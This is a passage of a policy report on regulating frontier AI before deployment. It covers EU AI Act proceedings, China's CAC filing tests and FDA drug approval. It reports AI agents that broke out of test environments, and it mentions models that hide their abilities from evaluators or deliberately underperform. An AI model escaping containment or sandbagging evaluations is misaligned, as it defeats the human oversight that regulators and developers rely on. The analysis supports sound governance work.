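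The Commission began with its mildest power, the request for information. By 1 September it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered some documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

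On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Even with a duty to report incidents, developers cannot report those they have not noticed.

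On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December, though the decision could slip to January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act apply to testing before release?

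Some lawyers think the Commission has no case, because the incidents happened while the companies were testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and he thought it a stretch to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped (reported in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

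The Commission's answer is that the exemption ends where the effects on Europe begin. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the OpenAI case qualifies. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, has since said much the same on the record. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, disagree with him. They say the rules do not cover research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

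Scannell's reading of the exemption seems better, because the text does not mention effects on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not include an accidental escape.

But the Commission has at least two other arguments. First, the duty to notify it of a large model can begin before release, so the Act must cover at least part of development. Second, the exemption no longer applies once a model goes on sale. Recital 97, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), preserves the duty to comply when a model reaches the market after such research. A developer selling a model that broke out of its test environment is required to have assessed the risk of losing control of it, and the escape is obvious evidence of whether it did so properly. Bloomberg's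 sources describe a related theory that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach would be weakest for a model that the company never released.

The dispute also affects the power to block a model. If the Act doesn't cover models under development, the Commission will find it hard to demand access to them under Article 92. It would also struggle to show that the developer had already broken the Act, which it must do to order interim measures. Before release, a developer may have breached little except the duty to notify. The power to keep a model off the market may therefore be narrow before release, when it would be most useful.

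### Staff, and access to American models

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. The New Indian Express reported that the office had around 125 staff by October. Benifei considers this nowhere near enough. He is probably right, because the safety unit has to read the reports on every frontier model sold in Europe and follow up incidents at several companies, although outside experts can do some of the testing.

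The Commission has not announced any compulsory evaluation under Article 92 and has dealt with developers informally, with mixed results. In the spring, before the powers took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with EU lawmakers and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). After the American export controls in June, the EU could not test Mythos for months, and an EU official has admitted that this could happen again. A developer could then face a European fine for refusing access and American penalties for granting it, a conflict that the AI Act cannot resolve.

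### Industry objections and the reply

In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the industry group CCIA Europe objected to much of the draft regulation on evaluations. Its main legal complaint was that the Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products, not against the models inside them. An implementing regulation cannot create a power that the Act does not contain. CCIA Europe also warned that blocking a model could disrupt the many products built on it, and that a block might be technically unworkable for open-source models.

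Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, disagreed. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), he argued that interim measures are indispensable because failures in a model can spread quickly to other companies and their users. He wanted the Commission to be able to use them after proceedings begin as well.

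The Commission kept the power, which still applies only before proceedings open. CCIA Europe's legal argument is serious, because the two articles on which the regulation rests authorise arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only speeds up the use of an existing power. The first developer to receive an order for interim measures will probably ask a court to decide.

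The two sides also disagreed about access. CCIA Europe wanted testers to use the ordinary programming interface where possible and to access the weights only as a last resort, because a leak could be disastrous. It argued that switching off logs would conflict with the developer's duty to keep the model secure. Uuk replied that testing through an interface misses some dangers, such as a model that deliberately underperforms, and that a developer watching the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. Both concerns are reasonable. If the AI Office wants the weights of a frontier model, it needs security comparable to the developer's, or it should test on the developer's premises.

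CCIA Europe won some changes. The minimum time to reply to preliminary findings rose from 14 days to 21, though the group had asked for four weeks, and developers can now raise concerns about an appointed expert's independence. Experts must also declare their interests, as Uuk had proposed. The final text does not include his request that the Commission publish summaries of its evaluations, so outsiders may never learn what officials found.

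### Acting after release

The European system is slower than the American one was in June. Lutnick's letter took two models offline within hours, whereas the Commission had still not opened proceedings four months after the July disclosures. Nobody was claiming that the escaped agents were still at large, so the delay has probably done little harm. Under the European system, developers also know which models the law covers, what they must send, how large a fine can be and where to appeal. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, this predictability seems worth the slower response, provided that the Commission is willing to use interim measures in an emergency.

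This arrangement works much less well for open-weight models. The Act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so their developers must run the same evaluations as everyone else. However, the Code allows developers to submit the Model Report on the day they put the weights online, when it is already too late for a recall to do much. Requiring the report a month before an open-weight model is published would solve much of this problem. Officials would have time to look for grounds to order interim measures, and developers of closed models could still release without waiting.

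## China's security assessment before public launch

Unlike the European Union, China requires approval before launch. A company must complete a security assessment and file its service with the state before it opens a chatbot or other generative AI product to the Chinese public. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs the system and can keep a product offline until it is satisfied. Most of the tests check for prohibited content, especially political content. They do little to measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

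### How a filing duty became an approval

The security assessment requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which CAC and several other authorities issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August, according to China Daily. An April 2023 draft would have made every provider assess its service before launch, and Baidu and other companies objected. According to a commercial guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, the final text covers only services that are open to the public in China and have "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization". In practice, officials apply it to nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

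*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account of the procedure, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Article 17 of the Measures requires providers to file under 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch. For generative AI, officials added a second, much harder procedure that companies had to complete before launch. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer said.

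Scholars disagree about whether this process amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies now only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan thinks the process is closer to licensing, because officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. Sheehan's description seems right for a company launching a chatbot on its own model, since Bit Wise found that regulators get access before launch and can stop the product from going online. Zhang's description fits the lighter procedure for apps built on another company's model.

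### An application, step by step

The company first works out which procedure applies. If its app only calls a model that another company has already filed, it registers with the local CAC office. If it built, fine-tuned or hosts the model itself, it needs the full national filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. It still applies through its provincial CAC office, usually after completing the older algorithm registration, which is mostly a formality.

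Next, the company tests its own service. Since 1 November 2025 it has had a national standard to follow, which CSET has translated into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. It lists 31 risks and describes three tests of a model's answers. The company writes its own questions for these tests.

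| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited or harmful content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks; people check the answers to at least 1,000 and software checks at least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions, at least 300 of them sampled | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions, at least 300 of them sampled | The model refuses no more than 5% |

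The third test stops a company from passing the assessment by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. The test questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Regulators worried about over-cautious filters, such as those that frustrate biologists using Anthropic's models, could adopt a similar test.

A model could reach the 90% pass mark while failing every question on a serious risk. A question bank of the minimum size could have only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and a model that answered all 25 badly could still score 97.5%. An average may be good enough for insults or inaccurate answers, but one bad answer about a weapon could do a great deal of harm.

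Under the standard, a company should also drop any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". It should keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords for its filters and update the list every week.

The application includes a self-assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the keyword list and the test questions. The company also gives the provincial office test accounts so officials can try the model before launch, but these provide only black-box access. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that CAC hands the testing to outside agencies. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the papers to Beijing. CAC does not publish what its testers ask, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the main concern.

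If officials are not satisfied with the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. One lawyer said it is not really possible to "fail". The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up or are still waiting. Article 17 sets no deadline for a decision, and the product stays offline until officials make one. A company that never gets a formal refusal has little to appeal.

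Estimates of how long this takes vary. Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that it had cut the average to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city was advertising its own efficiency, but it also had the most experience, with 216 filed models. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a national filing. Even two months is twice the maximum period of government access under the American order of June 2026.

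After launch, the company must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, and under the standard it should repeat its self-assessment after major updates. CAC can take down services that never filed, and app stores check compliance before listing an app, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that officials dealt with more than 14,000 noncompliant products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses.

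### The number of filings

Companies had completed 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Cui (2025) puts the national total at 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials accepted 133 national filings in September and October 2026, about two a day.

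ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these are counts of services, not of models or companies. Some of the latest filings are for AI that runs on a phone, and one is for a service that imitates a person. Services that imitate people have had their own rules since 15 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Companion services of this kind need a further assessment when they reach certain sizes, such as a million registered users.

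### Cyber and biological misuse

The first eight of the 31 risks fall under "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and encouraging separatism, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. The rest concern commercial violations, people's rights (such as privacy and reputation) and wrong or useless answers.

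None of the 31 listed risks mentions cyberattacks or biological weapons. A tester could perhaps classify instructions for making a weapon as a danger to national security, but that would only record that the model gave a forbidden answer. It would not measure how much the answer helps someone make the weapon, which Anthropic's expert panels try to do. A model that refuses reliably could therefore pass, even if it could still help anyone who got around its refusals.

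Official frameworks cover more than the launch tests do. In September 2025, CAC's standards committee, TC260, and the national computer emergency centre published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that terrorists could use models to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (People's Daily, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It also covered the loss of human control over AI. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

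TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September. It warns that people with little skill can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving a model instructions in ordinary language. It also describes models that hide their abilities from evaluators, and models that have broken out of test environments and entered real systems. It warns separately about open models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. Many of these warnings resemble those in American developers' system cards. A company can still pass the launch tests in the 2025 standard without measuring any of these risks.

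Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at a technical centre under the regulator, told state television that routine professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safeguards still have gaps. CNR carried his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

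Some Chinese researchers want models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, recommends such tests wherever the harm could spread quickly and be hard to reverse. Its writing group came from Chinese institutions, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent contributed. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance, and says that test results could justify restricting a model or postponing its deployment. It finds that most of the 24 countries it assesses are weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance than at setting up institutions.

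In May 2026, CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve how they detect and stop improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

### What needs no filing

The duty to file applies to services for the Chinese public, so a developer can use a new model internally for months without telling the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Business products face much lighter requirements, though insiders told Bit Wise that officials have sometimes extended the rules to cover them. A company can also launch abroad while it waits for approval at home.

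The duty doesn't cover publishing weights for download abroad either. This is a large gap, because most of China's leading developers publish weights. In October, the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Beijing has started to address this with export controls, the same tool that Washington used against Anthropic in June. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. They also proposed licences for exporting the weights and other core technology of leading models. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a model would need a licence if it meets any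 one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, but four had passed the second. Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final.

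The effect on open weights is less clear. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises easier procedures, such as automatic licensing, for other open-source exports. So a developer with a large model nearly ready has a reason to publish it before the rules take effect.

Chinese companies have nonetheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen. They connect this to the export proposal. Some of the work probably began before the proposal, since retraining a large model takes time, but the filing tests would have given the companies little reason to do it.

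### Two readings of the Chinese case

China's experience is decent evidence against the claim that prior approval must halt an AI industry. China has required approval for three years, and its AI industry has grown very quickly in that time. The country had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, and its best models are months behind the American ones. A shortage of computing power is a likelier reason for that lag than a two-month filing.

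China's security assessment is weaker evidence that officials could review dangerous capabilities at the same speed. Checking answers against a list of forbidden subjects takes little effort, and software can do much of it. Finding out whether a model can break into a power grid takes experts, secure computers and more access than a test account provides. But a regulator of frontier models would have perhaps a few dozen to examine each year, while CAC accepted 133 services in two months. One lawyer also told Bit Wise in 2024 that CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models.

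Critics of licensing see China as a warning. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, notes that China's pre-release review is part of a system that combines safety with industrial strategy and political control. He supports narrow testing in the United States but fears that it could gradually become a licensing regime. The political purpose of China's standard is plain from its list of risks, which begins with subversion. A company that needs CAC's approval will probably block more than the rules require, especially when it does not know what the official testers will ask.

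The Chinese case supports part of this warning, because officials turned a duty to file paperwork into a power to block models without any change to the text they were applying. It does not show a safety review turning into censorship. The system was about public opinion from the start, and the regulator only recently began giving much attention to weapons and cyberattacks in its frameworks.

Carvao proposes that Congress define which models need testing and for which risks, with time limits and clear standards. He also says appeal rights help make such testing less risky. China has published a standard for the tests that companies run on themselves, but no criteria for the tests that officials run, which decide whether a service can launch.

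## Drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the approval regime that people most often suggest as a model for AI. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must prove that it is safe and effective and get the agency's approval. Unlike China's internet regulator, the FDA agrees with the company before the main trials on what result would count as success.

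### How the FDA got the power

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as Salvador (2024) recounts in *Certified Safe*, a proposal for an approval regime for frontier models. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling.

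In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate. The drug would have been approved automatically if the FDA had not responded, so she repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Seventeen affected children were born in the United States, partly because the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials.

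The 1962 amendments dealt with both weaknesses by giving the FDA control over human trials and no longer letting a drug go on sale just because the agency had missed its deadline. They also required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. Reformers in Congress already wanted this requirement, which had little to do with thalidomide, since thalidomide worked as a sedative.

### From the first human trial to withdrawal

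In the United States, a company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug, but only has to notify the agency before testing it on people. The company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and can start after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. The company must then wait until the agency lifts the hold.

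Trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand. Each later phase exposes more people to the drug only after the previous one has produced some evidence about how dangerous it is.

The company and FDA staff agree beforehand on the end points, the outcomes used to judge whether the drug has worked. A company can also get written agreement on the design of a major trial, and the FDA can abandon that agreement later only if an important scientific problem comes to light. Agreeing beforehand protects the company from officials changing the standard and the public from a company picking the most flattering result afterwards.

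The company then submits everything, including data on individual patients. FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis and sometimes reach different conclusions, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). An official reading an AI developer's system card has no comparable data. Since 2007, the FDA has also had to publish the analysis behind its approvals.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees for reviews and the FDA promises to meet target dates. It aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. No law forces it to meet these targets, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. Committees of outside experts advise on difficult cases, and the agency can overrule them.

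If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it tells the company what is missing. The company can fix the problem, ask for a hearing or go to a federal appeals court, but the drug stays off the market in the meantime.

An approval often comes with conditions, such as warnings, limits on who may prescribe the drug, or further studies. The agency is much weaker after approval than before it. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports an analysis that found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. Congress strengthened the agency's post-approval powers in 2007, but a study of 560 drugs found no significant overall change in how soon the FDA first acted on a safety problem (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, as reported in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*).

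The FDA must normally give a drug's maker notice and the chance of a hearing before withdrawing an approval, although the health secretary can suspend the approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard. The ordinary process can take years. A large trial found in 2019 that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

### Fewer new drugs

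The best-known criticism of the 1962 amendments is a 1973 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Using data from before the amendments, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without them, compared with the actual number of about 16. He also looked for signs that the law had kept useless drugs off the market. If useless drugs had been common before 1962, their sales should have fallen once doctors had tried them, but he found little evidence of this. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

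Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. That suggests regulation caused only part of the decline. A review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 also found about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that the market was already removing ineffective drugs.

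Peltzman was probably right that proving effectiveness is expensive and that some useful drugs never appear as a result. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, puts the cost of the approval process at over $1.1 billion. The missing drugs are easy to overlook because patients who might have benefited from them do not know it. Blocking an AI model could likewise deprive people of benefits they never learn about.

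### Deadlines and safety problems

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's target dates had more safety problems later. Carpenter published corrected figures after the agency pointed out errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 later got the most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

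These percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few changes the result a lot. The drugs that took until the deadline may also have been harder to assess. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a richer dataset and found that decisions pile up just before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the paper had clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After addressing both problems, they found that the link between time limits and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer, but the objections are reasonable.

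In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) avoided part of this dispute by using unwritten deadlines. They found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. December accounts for 15.07% of American approvals, about twice the average for other months, according to the American Economic Association. Drugs approved during these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Adverse effects were about twice as common for end-of-year approvals, according to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* in Becker's Hospital Review.

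This is better evidence than the 2008 comparison, because the calendar is unrelated to how difficult a drug is to assess. It isn't conclusive, since officials may choose which applications to clear before a holiday. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes one of the three economists' proposed remedies, a "holding tank" in which officials would take a second look at some of the drugs approved in busy periods before giving final approval.

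Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, quoted in Psychiatric Times, wanted the FDA to rely more on staff and less on deadlines. Their advice would probably apply to AI too. If three developers finished models in the same week, a small agency with 30 days to review each would either rush or miss its deadlines.

### How strict the threshold should be

Two kinds of error are possible when a regulator relies on a trial. It can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). By convention, the chance of approving a useless drug must be no more than 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the limit would be if the aim were to minimise the expected harm to patients. In simplified form, they minimise

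p₀αC₁ + p₁βC₂

Before the trial, p₀ is the probability that the drug is useless and p₁ the probability that it works. The chances of a Type I and a Type II error are α and β, and C₁ and C₂ are the harm those errors do to patients. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, describes the full method, which also counts the patients who get an ineffective treatment during the trial and sets the number of patients and the pass mark together. The values of C₁ and C₂ come from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States.

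For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best limit was 23.9 to 27.8%, about ten times the conventional limit. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5%, stricter than the conventional limit. The 2015 version gives limits of 16.6% for cirrhosis and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

An example shows why the limit moves so far. Suppose a trial is just large enough that, with a 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless drug, it has a 20% chance of missing a drug that works. Raising the limit to 25% in the same trial cuts that 20% to about 1.7%. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the looser limit is better whenever rejecting a working drug harms patients more than about 1.2 times as much as approving a useless one (0.225 ÷ 0.183). This is probably the case for people who will otherwise die within months.

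The results depend on how the economists valued harms such as side effects. The limits also assume a standard trial with a fixed number of patients. But the basic point, that one error rate cannot suit every disease, is convincing, and it agrees with the decision rule for blocking a model. A law should not set the same pass mark for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download and for one the developer can switch off.

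The FDA has since become more open to related methods. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that the agency issued guidance on Bayesian trials for medical devices in 2010 but did not do so for drugs until recently. A Bayesian analysis combines a trial's data with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that the treatment works. The FDA's new draft guidance covers using these methods to support a drug's main claims of safety and effectiveness. Officials still have to decide how high the estimated probability must be.

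### What carries over to AI

The burden of proof is the part of drug approval that carries over to AI most easily. A company that must produce evidence before it can sell has a reason to pay for good tests. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI evaluation is at a similarly early stage, and a developer that had to convince a regulator would have more reason to improve its tests than one that only has to fill in a system card.

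Running an approval process also builds a regulator's expertise. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, a researcher who studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation describes how the agency gained its expertise by dealing with companies seeking approval. Officials who see every frontier model would learn which tests predict problems, while an agency that relies on voluntary access would see only what developers choose to show it.

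Agreed end points would help with a problem METR found in Anthropic's risk reports, where the company and its reviewer disagreed about whether models had already crossed a threshold. Before training ends, a developer and a regulator could settle which tests to run, how hard testers will try to draw out the model's abilities, and which scores will trigger more safeguards. Developers would also avoid learning of a government objection after launch, as Anthropic did in June 2026, three days after releasing its model.

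Staged access also suits AI, because developers often give a model to trusted partners before the public. Salvador thinks approval is practical because frontier developers follow much the same sequence of design, training, testing, deployment and monitoring, so a regulator can put checkpoints between the phases. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also treat the FDA as an example of how to control a product stage by stage. A law could copy the drug system's two defaults. A developer would notify officials before giving a model to a few partners, and could go ahead after a short wait unless the officials imposed a hold. It would need approval before a general release or an upload of weights, because a mistake at that stage would reach the most people.

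AI Now is more doubtful about applying the FDA's approach to frontier models. It thinks the approach suits finished applications, such as a tool that reads medical scans, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe for everything, but it is weaker if officials check only for a few catastrophic abilities, because they then mainly need to know what the model could do for an attacker.

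AI Now also wants developers to prove that their products work, as drug companies must. This seems less important for frontier models, because a programmer can usually see whether a model has fixed a bug, while a patient who recovers can't tell whether the pill was responsible. Evidence of benefits would still help an official estimate what would be lost by delaying a model's release.

### What does not carry over

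The pill on sale contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, so the trial results continue to apply. An AI developer, however, can change a model's filters overnight, connect it to new tools or retrain it, and any of these can change what the model does. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review. Reviewing every change would delay fixes to dangerous flaws, but without any new reviews, the model in use would soon differ from the one approved.

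Drug trials also measure the outcome that matters, or something close to it. Researchers give thousands of people the drug and count how many get better and how many fall ill. Evaluators can't run a similar trial to see whether a model helps terrorists carry out attacks, so they use substitutes, such as scores on virology questions. The FDA also accepts substitutes, which it calls surrogate end points, such as whether a tumour shrinks. But doctors can later check whether patients with shrinking tumours live longer, while there have been too few AI-assisted attacks to check virology scores in this way. Salvador considers the difficulty of demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling obstacle to his proposal.

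Drug companies can also wait longer for a review than AI developers can. A patent protects a drug for years, so its maker can survive a ten-month review. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A ten-month review would have kept the first model off the market until long after the second was ready, so a review of AI models has to take weeks, and much of the testing has to happen during training.

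The main risk of a drug falls on the person who takes it, who has usually discussed it with a doctor, so the FDA can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug. The danger from frontier models falls mostly on third parties, which makes the case for a power to block stronger for them than for drugs. This difference also removes a safeguard, because doctors and insurers can refuse a drug they distrust, whereas an attacker will seek out the model that a careful buyer would avoid.

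### Staff cuts and political pressure

The FDA has a clear statute, a long scientific tradition and a budget that reached $7.2 billion in 2024, though that budget also covers food and medical devices. CAISI has no statute of its own and a budget of about $15 million. Despite its advantages, the FDA has proved vulnerable since 2025.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost about 3,500 staff in early 2025, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. Between the start of 2025 and May 2026, ten people led its two main review centres, which handle drugs and biological products such as vaccines. Of the two previous directors, one had served for nine years and the other for almost four. The agency was trying to rebuild, but by the end of September the drug centre had a net gain of only ten employees and the biologics centre had lost 36. In November the agency still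 had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

The number of FDA decisions barely changed. The agency approved 56 novel therapies in 2025, down from 59 the year before, according to BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026). BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the agency made 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier, and approved 26 novel products, up from 19. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they lag behind events because much of the work on an approval happens months earlier. They also don't measure the quality of the decisions.

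There is more reason to worry about who was deciding, and why. In 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary introduced vouchers for very fast reviews of drugs that serve "national priorities", and the White House paired them with price cuts it had negotiated with drug companies. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* reports that the drug centre's director, George Tidmarsh, declined to sign approvals under the scheme. Sara Brenner, who was meant to sign in his place, also declined after looking into the legal issues. The agency found another official to sign. The health department says the programme puts rigorous scientific review first.

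Companies also learned that an agreement with the FDA can depend on who is in charge. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine. Moderna said the refusal contradicted the agency's earlier guidance. The FDA soon reversed the decision and approved the vaccine in August, after Prasad had left. In 2025 the FDA went against its advisory committees in three of seven cases, a much higher rate than in the previous five years. That alone doesn't prove interference, since seven cases is a small sample and committees can be wrong.

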